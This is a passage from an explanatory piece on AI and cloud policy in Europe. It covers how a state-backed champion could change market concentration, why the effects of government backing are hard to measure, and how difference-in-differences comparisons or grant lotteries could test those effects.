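If the champion takes customers from the hyperscalers in proportion to their size, the market becomes clearly less concentrated. If it takes them from small firms, the concentration index passes the American threshold of 1,800, and the market has four large companies instead of three. The index stays about the same if 6 of the champion's 15 points of market share come from the hyperscalers and 9 from small firms.

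The second outcome is plausible in Europe. A rule that requires an expensive certificate shuts out small domestic providers as well as foreign ones, and a ministry that already avoids American clouds may move from a local host to the champion. In that case, European providers' combined share would not change, even though the champion had grown eightfold. A government that wants to reduce dependence on American companies should therefore not judge a champion by its sales alone.

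### Why it is hard to say what policy caused

Governments tend to back firms that are already doing well. State investors bought shares in DeepSeek after it had become famous, and Mistral had raised a lot of private money before it won its largest public contracts. If such a firm keeps growing, a simple comparison with other firms overstates the effect of state backing, because the firm's success began earlier.

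The effect of state backing is also hard to isolate because prices, model quality, tariffs and new sovereignty rules all changed within about two years, and market shares reflect all of them together. Chinese models already had about half of the traffic among OpenRouter's largest vendors in April 2026, so the American order that cut off foreign users that June did not start developers' move to them.

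Most countries have at most one champion, so there is little to compare it with. Other labs in the same country make a poor control group, since the champion may have hired their engineers or won contracts they would otherwise have had. Labs abroad face different laws and customers.

CADA could make a better test possible, because governments may assign the same activity to different levels. Economists could compare how much each country spent with European providers on, say, its tax records before and after the rules began. With invented numbers, suppose the European share rises from 20% to 50% in the countries that chose level 3, and from 20% to 30% in those that chose level 2. The estimated effect of the stricter level is the difference between the two increases:

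(50 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 20 percentage points.

This method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rules. Countries that choose level 3 may already be keener to leave American providers, so economists should first check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rules. Private companies might also copy the stricter countries, which would make their home market look more European for a reason the comparison doesn't account for.

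Governments could test the effect of support for AI start-ups more directly by allocating it by lottery. If 200 qualified companies applied for supercomputer time and there was enough for 100, a lottery would create two groups that differed only by chance. After three years the government could compare their sales, survival and ability to raise money. It would need to publish the names of both winners and losers, or at least share them with researchers.

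A lottery cannot show whether one large champion changed a whole market. To find that out, governments would need to know what each new customer used before and why it switched. Public bodies could record this whenever they buy a cloud or AI service, along with the price and the rejected bids. They would have to start before CADA applies, because nobody can reliably collect the earlier figures once ministries have moved.
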